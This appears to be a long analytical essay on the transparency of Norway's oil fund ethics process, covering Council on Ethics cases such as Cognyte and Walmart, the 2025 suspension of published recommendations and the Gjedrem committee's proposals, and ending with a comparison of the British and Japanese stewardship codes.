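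Until 2015, the Council sent its recommendations to the Ministry of Finance, which made the final decision. After that, it sent them to Norges Bank, which decided instead. The change was meant to coordinate selling with engagement, according to Atta-Darkua's *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (2017). This made sense because NBIM was already meeting the same companies and voting at their shareholder meetings. But it also meant that an elected minister no longer approved each decision.

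In conduct cases, Norges Bank considered how serious the violations were, whether they were likely to recur, what the company had done about them, and whether engagement might work better than exclusion. It could also place a company under formal observation, normally for four years, and might exclude it later.

The fund usually sold its shares before the Bank published its decision and the Council published its recommendation, so that the news would not lower the price before the sale. This could delay publication for months. The Council on Ethics' *Norwegian wealth fund's ethics council recommended divestment from Hikvision* (2020) shows that the Council recommended excluding Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment, in January 2020 but did not publish the recommendation until September.

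The Council reviewed excluded companies every year and recommended readmitting those that no longer met the grounds for exclusion. Observation could also end when the grounds for it no longer applied. The Council on Ethics' *Published recommendations* describes a shipping company that had sent old vessels to unacceptable scrapyards and was removed from observation after adopting a new policy.

At the end of 2025, 115 companies stood excluded on the Council's recommendation and nine were under observation. Norges Bank had a further 11 coal companies under observation on its own initiative. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* gives these totals for the years in which the Bank made the decisions:

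| What Norges Bank did, 2015–2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Excluded on the Council's recommendation | 88 |
| Observed, as the Council recommended | 16 |
| Observed, though the Council recommended exclusion | 7 |
| Engaged, though the Council recommended exclusion or observation | 10 |
| Revoked an exclusion | 20 |

For 17 companies, the Bank thus chose a milder measure than the Council had recommended. *The Private Law of Public Law* (Backer, 2021) discusses one of them, the German industrial group Thyssenkrupp. The Council recommended placing the company under observation, but the Bank chose active ownership instead. The Council was not allowed to recommend such engagement, so some of these differences may reflect its narrower choice of measures more than a different view of the company. Readers could still see where the two bodies differed, because both the recommendation and the decision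 were published.

### The case against Cognyte

Cognyte is an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, mostly to governments. Norway's fund held 0.87 percent of its shares at the end of 2021, worth 79 million kroner. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022), dated June 17, sets out the evidence, the company's reply and the Council's reasoning in eight pages.

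The Council admitted that surveillance companies are hard to investigate because their products are meant to work in secret. It relied on public information and its correspondence with Cognyte. The most recent evidence was a December 2021 report by Meta, the owner of Facebook, that Cognyte had used fake profiles on Meta's platforms to deceive people and collect data. The targets included journalists and politicians. Meta deleted about 100 accounts.

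Much of the other evidence concerned Verint, the company that spun off Cognyte in 2021. Amnesty International said it had seen documents showing that a telecommunications company in South Sudan paid Verint at least $762,236 between 2015 and 2017 at the authorities' request. The country's security service was accused of torture and murder. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz had quoted a man with experience of Verint training in Azerbaijan as saying he had been asked how to discover people's "sexual inclinations" through Facebook.

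The Council then had to show why this history mattered for Cognyte's future. Cognyte had taken over Verint's surveillance business, including its customers and staff, and said around 90 percent of its revenue came from existing customers. It also adapted its software to each customer and provided training and maintenance, so its involvement continued after the sale. The Council concluded that Cognyte must have known about its customers' records and could foresee the abuse.

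Cognyte replied that it respected human rights and that its products helped prevent crime and terrorism, though it could not fully protect itself against misuse. It would not discuss specific allegations. It told the Council that Meta had not taken "any actions against Cognyte", but did not answer questions about deleted accounts or a ban. In its annual report, however, Cognyte acknowledged that Meta had found it in breach of the platforms' terms. The Council said it had received "only superficial answers" about how Cognyte would avoid contributing to abuses in future, and this decided its assessment of the risk.

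Anyone can follow the footnotes and look for weak points. For example, several sources support the South Sudan allegation, but the claims about Verint's sales to Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Bahrain and Peru all rest on one 2018 Haaretz article. The Council's wording also shifts, at least in the English translation. In the summary, it wrote that the company must have known that some customers "have been accused" of extremely serious violations, but in the final assessment it wrote that the company must have known that they "are guilty" of them. Earlier in the same text, the Council had said it took no position on whether states were responsible for violations.

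These flaws don't invalidate the case, since the Meta evidence was recent and Cognyte hardly engaged with it. A critic could find them only because the Council published its reasoning.

Norges Bank excluded Cognyte that December. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway's Pension Fund Global Excludes 3 Firms Over Human Rights Violations* reports that the bank said it had considered other measures and did not find them appropriate. This was a brief answer to whether engagement might have worked, the one question the Council could not take up. The Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies* still listed Cognyte at the end of 2025.

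### Walmart and the critics

The exclusion of Walmart in 2006 caused the Council's first major international row. The Council argued that the company employed minors in breach of international rules, bought from suppliers with dangerous working conditions, discriminated against women over pay and stopped its workers from forming unions. It said the case was special because of the sum of these violations and because they appeared to be a deliberate practice. The Council had asked Walmart to comment in September 2005 and received no answer.

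Norges Bank, which managed the fund, did not want to sell its shares in Walmart. In January 2006 it told the ministry that using its ownership rights might improve Walmart's conduct, though this would require patience. The finance minister, Kristin Halvorsen, agreed that this was generally the best way to influence a company, but thought it unlikely to reduce the risk enough in Walmart's case. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Two companies* (2006), which announced the exclusion on June 6, quotes the Bank's letter and responds to it, so readers could compare the two arguments.

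The American ambassador to Norway, Benson Whitney, called the system unfair, inconsistent and hypocritical. Mellgren wrote in *Norway mixes oil, money and ethics* that 12 of the 18 companies excluded since 2004 were American. Whitney complained that Norway punished Walmart for allegedly discouraging unions while keeping shares in companies from countries that allowed no unions, or only state ones.

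Gro Nystuen, who chaired the Council, denied any bias against America. She told the Los Angeles Times that 35 to 40 percent of the portfolio had to be in American companies, so the fund would replace Walmart with another American share. This shows that Norway was not pulling money out of the United States, but it doesn't explain why the Council picked Walmart. The product criteria explain the high number of American companies on the list more convincingly. At least nine of the 12 were there for involvement in nuclear weapons or cluster bombs, which the criteria banned wherever the maker was based.

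Whitney's point about unions is stronger. A free press, active unions and open courts produce the evidence the Council needs, so companies in open societies are easier to catch. Even in 2025 the Council on Ethics reported that monitoring services covered large Western companies best. Asian companies made up more than half of the fund's holdings by number but 29 percent of the companies the Council assessed. The Council tried to correct for this by sending consultants to factories in countries where journalists rarely report on working conditions, but it could not always do so in the worst places because of the danger to investigators.

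The Council was also criticized for its sources. For Walmart, it used newspaper reports, lawsuits, and information from lawyers and campaign groups. It kept some sources secret at their request, and said it did not need to prove each claim. Whitney objected that an official accusation of bad ethics could do a company serious economic harm.

The Council could answer that it was assessing risk, and that the consequence was a sale of shares rather than a fine. Some of its most damaging evidence also came from Walmart, whose own checks of 5,300 suppliers in 2004 found that 46 percent did not pay minimum wages and benefits and 31 percent had no record of their workers' ages. The secret sources are harder to defend, because neither Walmart nor the public could test them.

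Some critics saw the exclusions as a way of conducting foreign policy. Backer (2009), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds as Regulatory Chameleons*, describes Norway's approach as public governance of companies abroad through private investment. The American embassy seems to have taken a similar view, since Whitney complained to the finance ministry in person. Nystuen said Norway only wanted to avoid complicity, and that "we are not saying these are bad companies". But she also thought fear of a public exclusion might make some companies more careful.

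The Council's main protection against this charge was its use of international conventions, which Norway had not written alone. It also made its ethical assessments without regard to Norway's political interests. Norway's defence ministry kept buying from several excluded arms companies, which critics saw as hypocritical but which also suggests that the exclusions were not meant as sanctions. The criteria were still political, since the government chose which products and kinds of conduct they covered.

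In *The Turn to Ethics* (2008), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman examined the unclear meaning of "complicity" and contrasted the sale of Walmart shares with the decision to keep shares in companies that operated in Myanmar. He argued that ethical investment might help create legal norms by giving people a language for claiming rights, but that it might also replace such norms and provide "illusory rather than genuine accountability".

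Walmart's silence supports the second possibility. The Council had no power to make the company answer, and the workers in the report got no remedy from the sale. One could reply that the published recommendation was also meant to let Norwegians judge what their own fund owned and why it sold. It could do that well even if it did little to hold Walmart to account.

### What exclusion did to companies

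Several researchers have used event studies to test whether exclusion hurt companies. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the wider market's movements. Atta-Darkua found that excluded companies lost 1.75 percent of their value, or about $185 million on average, from two days before the announcement to five days after it. The loss disappeared within two working weeks.

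In her ownership data, pension funds and endowments reduced their holdings after an exclusion, while index funds and funds that seek high dividends increased theirs relative to other funds. Investors who cared less about the ethical problem apparently bought the shares at a discount and pushed the price back up.

Berle and colleagues studied the 189 companies that Norway excluded between 2005 and 2021. They found no lasting fall in share prices, either around the announcement or during the period when the fund was selling. Three other event studies they cite, including a later version of Atta-Darkua's, found a short-term fall of between 0.2 and 1.7 percent.

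Berle and colleagues also found that excluded shares returned about 5 percent a year more than a standard model of risk predicted. One explanation is that many investors avoid such companies, which keeps their shares cheap and makes it more expensive for them to raise money. If so, a company should gain by getting off the list, and the extra return did vanish for companies that Norway readmitted. But Berle and colleagues found no evidence that Norway's decisions caused the difference. Their estimate suggests that ethical exclusions can cost an investor money. Clark and Monk raised this concern in *The Norwegian Government Pension Fund*, arguing that Norway had put ethics ahead of efficient investment.

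Only 26 of the 189 companies (14 percent) had their exclusions revoked. Several of these were arms makers that had stopped producing cluster munitions, but others had just sold the business that led to their exclusion. Norway excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 over environmental damage from the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, and readmitted it in 2019 after it sold its interest in the mine. The sale ended Norway's connection to the mine through Rio Tinto but did not by itself reduce the pollution.

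Studies disagree on whether exclusion changes companies' conduct. *Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, by Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, examined 156 companies excluded up to 2019. It found that their emissions fell relative to their size, their environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores improved, and their spending on equipment and research rose. The changes were larger after 2015, when many companies were under growing pressure over climate change anyway. The study controlled for differences between industries, but Norway's influence is still hard to separate from that wider pressure.

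By contrast, *Can Publicly Disclosed Ethical Exclusions Change Ownership Structures and Firm Behavior?* reports no average change in ESG performance, sales or debt, and improvement only when many other investors sold too. Other institutions excluded the companies on Norway's list seven times more often than other companies, and sovereign wealth funds were the most likely to follow in the short term. Some of these investors may have copied Norway, and others may have reached the same conclusion from the same public evidence.

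Norway lifted Walmart's exclusion in 2019. By then the company had settled the labour lawsuits that the Council had cited and introduced certification and audits for its suppliers. Thirteen years had passed since the exclusion, and the lawsuits had given Walmart a reason to change, so the exclusion was at most partly responsible for these changes.

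## Why did Norway stop publishing new ethics assessments in 2025?

The Council on Ethics stopped publishing new assessments because in November 2025 Norway's government took away its power to recommend exclusions. The government feared that the Council would soon recommend selling some of the fund's largest holdings. The dispute had started three months earlier with complaints that the fund was excluding too few companies.

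### The dispute over Israeli holdings

In August 2025, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund had invested in an Israeli company that maintained bombers used in Gaza. Norway was about to hold a general election, and the fund's Israeli shares became one of the big issues of the campaign (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). The leader of the Red Party demanded an extraordinary session of parliament. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party (SV), said her party would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had pulled out of a number of companies.

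The company in the story was Bet Shemesh Engines. The Council had already assessed it and found no grounds to recommend exclusion or observation, according to *Er Oljefondet et politisk verktøy* (2025), a note from the Norwegian think tank Civita. The rules did not oblige the Council to publish its reasons for leaving a company alone, so even the old system disclosed little about cases like the one that set off the dispute.

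NBIM urgently reviewed its 61 Israeli holdings and sold 11 of them. On August 18 it announced that it would also exclude six companies with links to the West Bank and Gaza, according to Ynet's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund dumps 6 Israeli companies from portfolio*. As usual, it withheld the names until it had sold the shares. Some newspapers guessed, and The Algemeiner described all six as Israeli in the headline *Norway Wealth Fund Excludes Six Israeli Companies Linked to West Bank, Gaza* (2025). A week later the fund named five Israeli banks and Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery.

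### Caterpillar and the case after it

The case against the banks was consistent with earlier decisions. The Council regarded Israeli settlements in the West Bank as illegal and had recommended excluding companies that built them or supplied them with critical infrastructure. The banks had helped finance settlement construction.

Caterpillar was less directly involved in the harm, because it did not demolish anything itself. According to the Council on Ethics' annual report, the company delivered bulldozers to authorities in its home country, the United States. The machines were then modified for military use and used in the "widespread, illegal destruction of Palestinian property". The Council still found an unacceptable risk that Caterpillar was contributing to serious violations.

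Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026) reports that the US State Department said it was very concerned. The Norwegian finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, was also worried about what might follow. Tollersrud's *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (2026), an analysis for the state broadcaster NRK, reports that he saw an imminent danger that the argument used against Caterpillar would force the fund out of a large American technology company too, which it doesn't name. Stoltenberg said that selling some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund.

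An index fund owns a slice of nearly every company in a market, in proportion to each company's size. Leaving out a small weapons maker or palm oil producer barely affects its returns, but leaving out one of the largest companies can make them differ widely from the market's. At the end of 2025, North American companies made up 57 percent of the value of the shares held by Norway's fund, but only a fifth of the companies it held.

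The reasoning in the Caterpillar decision might have been extended to companies that sell computing services to governments, since they too might supply a general-purpose product that a state then uses for abuses, but the decision didn't settle such a case. In judging companies' links to conflicts, the Council on Ethics considered how important a company's contribution was to the violation, whether the supplies were sporadic, and whether the company had adapted its product for use in the conflict. It also declined to recommend excluding every company on the UN's list of businesses with ties to the settlements. So it might well have distinguished a cloud service from a bulldozer. If the case had got that far, the Council would have had to explain the difference in public, where readers could have compared its explanation with the Caterpillar recommendation.

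Norges Bank could also have refused to follow the Council, as it had for 17 companies since 2015. But the old guidelines required it to explain any such refusal publicly, which would have been awkward here because an honest explanation might have been that the shares were too valuable to sell. The guidelines allowed the Bank to prefer engagement "for other reasons", but they did not mention the size of a holding or the anger of a foreign government.

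### Parliament's decision

On October 23, after the election, Stoltenberg told the Storting that he would review the ethical rules. On November 4, Labour's parliamentary group proposed pausing much of the Council's work, and the Storting adopted the proposal the same day. There was no ordinary committee stage or prior hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. By contrast, companies facing exclusion for their conduct had been able to comment on a draft.

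The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted with Labour. Bergstø, whose party normally supports the government, called Labour's conduct a betrayal.

Three days later the Ministry of Finance issued interim guidelines, which took effect immediately. The government also appointed a nine-member committee, chaired by former Norges Bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to review the whole framework. In the committee's mandate, the government warned that the fund would find it harder to remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies. Cecilie Hellestveit, the Council's specialist in the law of war, resigned.

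### The old rules and the interim rules

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) kept every ethical criterion, from cluster munitions to gross corruption, but changed what happens to a company that meets one of them.

| Matter | Old guidelines | Interim guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the fund out of companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations | Identify such companies, so that the Bank can consider acting as an owner |
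| Makers of banned weapons, tobacco and cannabis | The fund must not invest | The Council identifies them to the Bank |
| Companies with unacceptable conduct | The Bank may exclude or observe them | The Council identifies them to the Bank |
| The Council's role | Recommends exclusion, observation or an end to either, and gives its grounds | Informs the Bank; makes recommendations only on ending exclusion or observation |
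| The company's rights | May give its side early and, in conduct cases, comment on a draft | None specified |
| The Bank's role | Decides on exclusion and observation | Follows up as an ordinary owner; may lift existing exclusions and observations |
| Publication of cases | The Bank's decisions, the Council's recommendations, and the Bank's explanation when it chooses another measure | Only decisions and recommendations to lift an exclusion or observation |
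| Ownership work in ethics cases | The Bank publishes its progress every year | No such duty |
| List of excluded and observed companies | Public | Public |

The Council now writes "risk assessments" instead of recommendations. It says it applies the same threshold and largely the same methods as before, including contact with companies. Its chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, wrote in the annual report that the results "will not be published".

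This means the public will hear only about companies that improve. The Council will publish an account of how an excluded company reformed, but if another company starts using forced labour, the Council will tell the Bank, and neither has to make it public.

The change also applied to cases already under way. The Council had recommended action on 19 companies in 2025, and by the time of its annual report, it and the Bank had published their papers on eight of them. Any recommendation still awaiting a decision on November 7 became only "information" for the Bank. In December the Council sent its first risk assessment, about a company with ties to settlements in the West Bank. The annual report doesn't name the company. A year earlier, such a case might eventually have led to a public document like the one on Cognyte.

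The Bank can respond to such an assessment by talking to the company, voting at its meetings or selling the shares within its ordinary investment mandate. NBIM still publishes its votes, as it did for BP in April 2026, but these records won't show whether a vote against a director had anything to do with the Council. An ordinary sale can also go unannounced, whereas ethical exclusions were announced. Civita supposes that the fund publicized these exclusions partly to draw attention to its position on the ethical issue.

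The effect on public debate was already visible by October 2026. Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red Party complained that the value of the fund's Israeli shares had grown twice as fast as the rest of the fund in the first half of the year. Wergeland and Lydersen point out that rising share prices caused the increase, and that the fund now owned shares in fewer Israeli companies than in the summer of 2025. Anyone can check both facts from the fund's holdings, but outsiders have no way of knowing whether the Council had warned the Bank about any of the remaining companies.

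Parliament can still question the people in charge. Its finance committee invited the governor of Norges Bank, NBIM's chief executive and Stoltenberg to an open hearing on May 5, 2026 (Stortinget, 2026). Members can ask about policy there, but they can't easily ask about a company if they don't know its name.

### Trust at home and position abroad

Stoltenberg defended the review by saying it had become harder to decide what counts as contributing to serious violations. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) mentions longer chains of subcontractors, the blurring line between civilian and military technology, and the worst security situation since the Second World War. These are good reasons to revise the criteria, but weaker reasons for the Council to stop publishing new assessments in the meantime,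 because readers most need to see the reasoning when cases are unclear.

In a speech in February 2026, Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, argued more directly that some ways of managing the fund might strengthen confidence in it at home while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad. She said this was something "we must dare to speak about". Over half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, which reported the speech. Bache also wanted any new framework to be clear about who is responsible for what and realistic about what responsible investment can achieve.

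Publicity is a large part of this problem. The fund can quietly sell a company's shares without accusing anyone, but a published recommendation is an official Norwegian document that links a named foreign company to serious abuses, often by a foreign state. The Norwegian government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that others may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. The American ambassador had complained in similar terms over Walmart in 2006. Norway put up with the complaint then, but the fund has since become one of the largest in the world, and a reaction would now do Norway more harm.

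An older argument for secrecy is that constructive talks with companies depend on some confidentiality, which limits what the Council and the Bank can reveal while a case is open. The Norwegian government (2021) restated this view in a letter about the Council's work. That seems right, but the old system already allowed for it by publishing only after a decision. The argument supports delaying publication, but the interim rules set no date for ending the silence over a case.

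Until shortly before the suspension, the government had itself supported openness. Its previous review committee wrote in 2020 that publishing the Council's thorough recommendations gave the fund a degree of openness unmatched internationally, and that this publication had to continue. *The Government Pension Fund 2025*, the government's white paper for that year, described transparency as "important to preserve the legitimacy of the Fund" and the confidence of parliament and the public, though it accepted some limits for financial reasons.

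Brandtzæg agreed that geopolitical changes justified a review, and the Council offered to contribute its experience. But the Council also said that the old guidelines had generally worked well in protecting the ethical concerns on which politicians agreed. Brandtzæg added that the Council had followed the guidelines and the expert reports that parliament had endorsed, not opinions in the public debate, a statement that counters any suggestion that it had given in to the campaign over Gaza.

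Hellestveit, no longer a member, could be blunter, and called the 20 years of the open model a great success. *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026) reports her view that Norway had lost power as a driver of ethical investment. She and Stoltenberg both assume that the published decisions had influence abroad, but they disagree about whether Norway should want that influence.

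Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, warned that weakening the Council would invite political interests at home and abroad to put more pressure on the Norwegian authorities. I find this the most persuasive objection, because a government can cite an independent body and its fixed criteria when another government complains. After November 2025, anyone who dislikes an ethical decision knows that the procedure can change within a day.

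When the trade union confederation LO sought assurances about the replacement, Stoltenberg told it that the framework from 2027 would build on the UN's principles for business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, according to LO (2026). But Parliament had accepted in 2021 that neither the criteria nor the threshold for exclusion should follow directly from such standards, so the assurance doesn't settle what either will be. It also doesn't settle how much the Council may publish.

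*Til hvilken pris*, by the humanitarian organization and campaigner Norsk Folkehjelp, cites a survey in which 73 percent of Norwegians preferred the fund to earn a little less if that helped to avoid human rights abuses. The question was about ethical investment, not publication, and "a little less" understates what the fund could lose by selling one of the world's largest companies.

### What the review committee proposed

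Gjedrem's committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on October 15, 2026. One of the nine members was a professor at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarizes the main proposals.

The Council would remain independent and keep assessing companies, but it would not recommend a measure. If it found a risk of serious breaches, the Bank would decide what to do and would normally try engagement first. Exclusion would return as an option if engagement failed. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, because the committee thought extensive exclusions might reduce the fund's long-term returns.

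FriFagbevegelse's *Ny rapport om Oljefondet* (2026) quotes Gjedrem insisting that the fund is not, has never been and should not become a fund for exerting influence. This is odd, because the proposal makes influencing companies the normal first step. He presumably meant that the fund should engage with companies to reduce the ethical risk in its own portfolio, not to improve the world.

The committee recommended restoring only some of the earlier transparency. NHH reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should continue to be public, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the Bank's board would not be. Together, these accounts suggest that outsiders would see the Bank's reasons for an exclusion but not the Council's own assessment. If the Bank chose engagement or did nothing, they would apparently see neither.

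That gap would matter more under the new system. The Bank seldom chose engagement under the old rules, and when it did, the public got the Council's case, the Bank's explanation and a yearly account of progress. If engagement becomes the usual first step in serious cases, some may stay at that stage for years, and the Bank would decide in private how long to wait.

The remaining reasons are also harder to test when only one institution writes them. When Norway excluded Walmart, readers could see that the Bank and the minister disagreed about engagement, and why. Under the committee's proposal, as far as these accounts describe it, the Bank would write the only public explanation.

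The proposal that attracted most attention would let the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers based in the United States, Britain or France, the three Norwegian allies recognized as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fund would still have to avoid makers based elsewhere. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, from which Norway is buying frigates, could return to the fund. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that the country relied on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund could not own the companies that made it credible. Knut Kjær, the fund's first chief executive, had already complained about the arms purchases in a 2025 Reuters story carried by bbc.bm.

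### Reactions and the next steps

Oda Indgaard of the Greens called the proposals "completely crazy" and said adopting them would be an ethical collapse. Bergstø said the report showed what a mistake it had been to pause the Council. The Liberals called the nuclear exception enormously problematic, and the Norwegian Red Cross said such investments were indefensible on ethical and humanitarian grounds.

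The Conservatives considered the report a good starting point. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party welcomed it and said the fund should not be "an instrument of foreign policy", according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Labour was divided. The leader of its youth wing and Raymond Johansen, a former party secretary who now runs Norsk Folkehjelp, opposed investing in nuclear weapons. Stoltenberg declined to take a position on the committee's specific proposals.

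Hardly any of these politicians seem to have said much about whether the Council should publish its assessments. Objecting to the pension fund's investment in a bomb maker is easier than objecting to the lack of published assessments, though the latter would affect far more companies.

The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the government would put the report out to consultation before making a proposal. When the government appointed the committee, Reuters expected parliament to vote on the new rules in June 2027. The interim guidelines apply until a new framework is in place. The parties that passed the suspension could presumably pass a new framework too, but Labour needs the Greens and SV for its budgets, which gives those two parties some leverage.

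### Reasons and like cases

Citizens can use a published reason to predict how the owner will treat the next similar company, which makes publishing it risky for the owner. Norway could easily be consistent while the next similar company was another small supplier, but according to Stoltenberg, the reasoning on Caterpillar might also have applied to one of the fund's most valuable holdings. A state that published its grounds for blocking one AI model could face the same difficulty when a more valuable developer released a similar one.

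Publication was probably not the whole cause. The United States objected to the exclusion itself, which would eventually have been visible in the fund's holdings. The Council would also have applied the same tests to a technology company even if nobody outside the Bank had read its work. And the government stopped the recommendations as well as their publication, so it evidently feared the sales themselves, as well as the embarrassment of explaining why it had made some and not others.

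The government could instead have written an explicit exception, as the committee did for nuclear weapons. The committee gave its reason for that exception and was harshly criticized for it. Norway could adopt a similar rule for its largest holdings, under which the Bank may keep a company if selling it would cost too much. The committee's proposal on financial considerations comes close to this. Voters could then debate how much is too much, provided that the Bank had to announce each time it relied on the rule. If the Council's advice stays secret whenever the Bank decides against exclusion, voters won't know when the Bank has used the rule.

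## What do stewardship codes require, and have they worked?

Norway wrote the disclosure rules for its own fund, so it could suspend them within days. Under a stewardship code, an outside body sets the standard and investors sign up to report against it. Britain introduced its code in 2010, after Sir David Walker's review of corporate governance at banks recommended one. Other countries, including Malaysia and South Africa, followed over the next seven years, and Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) lists them in its *Secretariat Briefing Pack* (2024). Regulators wrote some of these codes, and investors' associations wrote those in Italy, Australia and the United States.

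### Who signs and who checks

Signing a stewardship code is voluntary in both Britain and Japan. The signatories are asset owners such as pension funds, the asset managers who invest for them, and service providers such as proxy advisers. The final list for the 2020 version of Britain's code had 291 signatories, with £57.3 trillion under management, according to LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition*. Only 75 were asset owners.

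The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees British auditors and company reporting, runs the UK code. Under *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), an investor submits a report that its governing body has approved and a senior officer has signed. If the FRC accepts the report, the investor must publish it and joins the list of signatories. The only penalty for a new applicant whose report falls short is staying off the list. Being listed does seem to matter to firms. The FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025) records that several investors wanted a gentler transition to the new code because signatory status is commercially sensitive. The FRC agreed, and let existing signatories that applied in 2026 keep their places while they learned the new format.

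The FRC assesses only the quality of a fund's stewardship report. It can object to a poor explanation of a vote, but it doesn't rule on whether the fund voted well.

Japan's list is easier to join and to stay on. An investor notifies the FSA that it accepts the code and publishes the required disclosures on its own website. After the latest revision of the code, the FSA expected existing signatories to update their disclosures by the end of 2025. At that date the list had 350 investors, of whom 282 had accepted the revised code, according to Mondo Visione's *Japan Financial Services Agency* (2026). The other 68 stayed on the list, and readers can identify them only by checking a column in a spreadsheet.

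### Two kinds of explanation

Japan's code works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a signatory may reject a principle if it gives a reason. For example, the code expects investors to publish their votes company by company. An investor that thinks this inappropriate in its circumstances can publish totals for each type of proposal instead, but it has to explain why.

Britain's stewardship code has used "apply and explain" since 2020, which means signatories have to accept the principles and show how they put them into practice. Principle 4 of the current code is that signatories "actively exercise their rights and responsibilities". Investors in listed shares report on this by linking to their voting records, stating what proportion of their shares they voted and explaining some of their votes.

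The British and Japanese codes differ less than their labels suggest. British signatories can leave out the principles on engagement, voting or outside managers if the activity covers less than about a tenth of their assets. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) encourages investors that comply to describe what they did, which the country's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) calls "Comply and Explain".

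### The British code since 2010

The first British code had seven one-sentence principles, and the 2012 revision changed little. In 2010 Brian Cheffins, a professor of corporate law at Cambridge, argued that the code's "Achilles heel" was its focus on British fund managers, pension funds and insurers. As Sutter (2012) summarizes the argument, these institutions had dominated companies' share registers 20 years earlier, but had since been displaced by overseas investors, hedge funds and private individuals, for whom the code was not mainly written. The FRC now describes the code as extensively used by global as well as British signatories, which partly answers the criticism, though signing is still voluntary for overseas investors.

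In 2016 the FRC began sorting signatories to its stewardship code into tiers, hoping they would raise their standards to reach the top one. It placed only 40 there at first. Two years later the top tier held 200 of the 278 signatories, because more of them had expanded their policy statements, according to Sir John Kingman's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018). The FRC had mostly checked what the statements contained, not whether the investors achieved anything. Kingman recommended that a revised code focus on outcomes. If the code still produced only boilerplate, he wrote, the government should seriously consider abolishing it.

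The FRC responded with a much longer code in 2020, which required signatories to report the results of their stewardship in detail. The FRC had its own future to consider too, since Kingman had also recommended replacing it with a stronger regulator.

Investors then complained that signing had become a bureaucratic exercise. The political mood had also changed, and in 2023 the government added growth and competitiveness to the FRC's remit (Cheffins and Reddy, 2026, *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement*). The code that took effect in January 2026 is shorter again.

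| | 2010 and 2012 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for investors | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Basis | Comply or explain | Apply and explain | Apply and explain |
| Voting | A policy on voting and on disclosing votes | Voting records, and reasons for some or all votes | Voting records, proportion of shares voted, reasons for some votes, conflicts of interest |
| Engagement | A policy on when to escalate, and willingness to act with other investors | Separate principles on engagement, collaboration and escalation, with outcomes | One principle, with examples and progress |
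| Background on policies and staff | Public statement | Every year, until the FRC relaxed this in 2024 | Every four years |

To escalate means to put more pressure on a company when talking hasn't worked, for example by voting against a director. Some respondents feared that merging the three engagement principles would make escalation look less important. The FRC answered that escalation and collaboration are tools, not ends in themselves, and that an investor may not need to use them in a given year. It kept both in the reporting prompts.

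The FRC also changed the definition of stewardship. It removed the 2020 version's reference to value for clients "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society", because some readers thought this phrase obliged every signatory to deliver those benefits separately. *Definition Downgrade* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reported criticism of the removal. Under the new introduction, investors are still expected to have regard to the economy, the environment and society, but because their beneficiaries' interests depend on them.

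The most important change for voting may be a shift in emphasis that lets signatories choose which votes to explain. The 2020 code singled out the votes that most needed a reason, including votes against the board and votes that departed from the investor's own policy. The FRC still wants balanced reports that include setbacks, but a fund could satisfy the new prompt with a few uncontroversial examples and leave out its most controversial vote.

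The FRC expects the new code to cut the volume of reporting by 20 to 30 percent. It also added principles for proxy advisers, investment consultants and firms that engage with companies on investors' behalf. About two thirds of the 182 written responses to its consultation came from asset managers, asset owners and service providers. These groups have to write the reports, so it isn't surprising that they wanted shorter ones, although some also warned the FRC against lowering the standard.

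### Vote disclosure in Japan and the European Union

Japan's code dates from 2014. Under a 2017 revision, investors should disclose how they voted on each agenda item at each company, as the FSA set out in *Additional information expected to be disclosed along with the revision* (2017). Many Japanese asset managers belong to financial groups that also do business with the companies whose shares they hold. The FSA wanted to dispel the suspicion that these managers voted to please the group's customers. Critics feared that people would look only at whether votes were for or against, and that investors would start voting mechanically. The FSA thought openness to the people whose money was invested mattered more.

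A further revision in 2020 partly addressed this objection. Asset managers should now explain votes that are important to their dialogue with a company, including those where they may have a conflict of interest or where the vote seems inconsistent with their policy. They should do so whether they vote for or against, whereas NBIM promises reasons only when it opposes a board.

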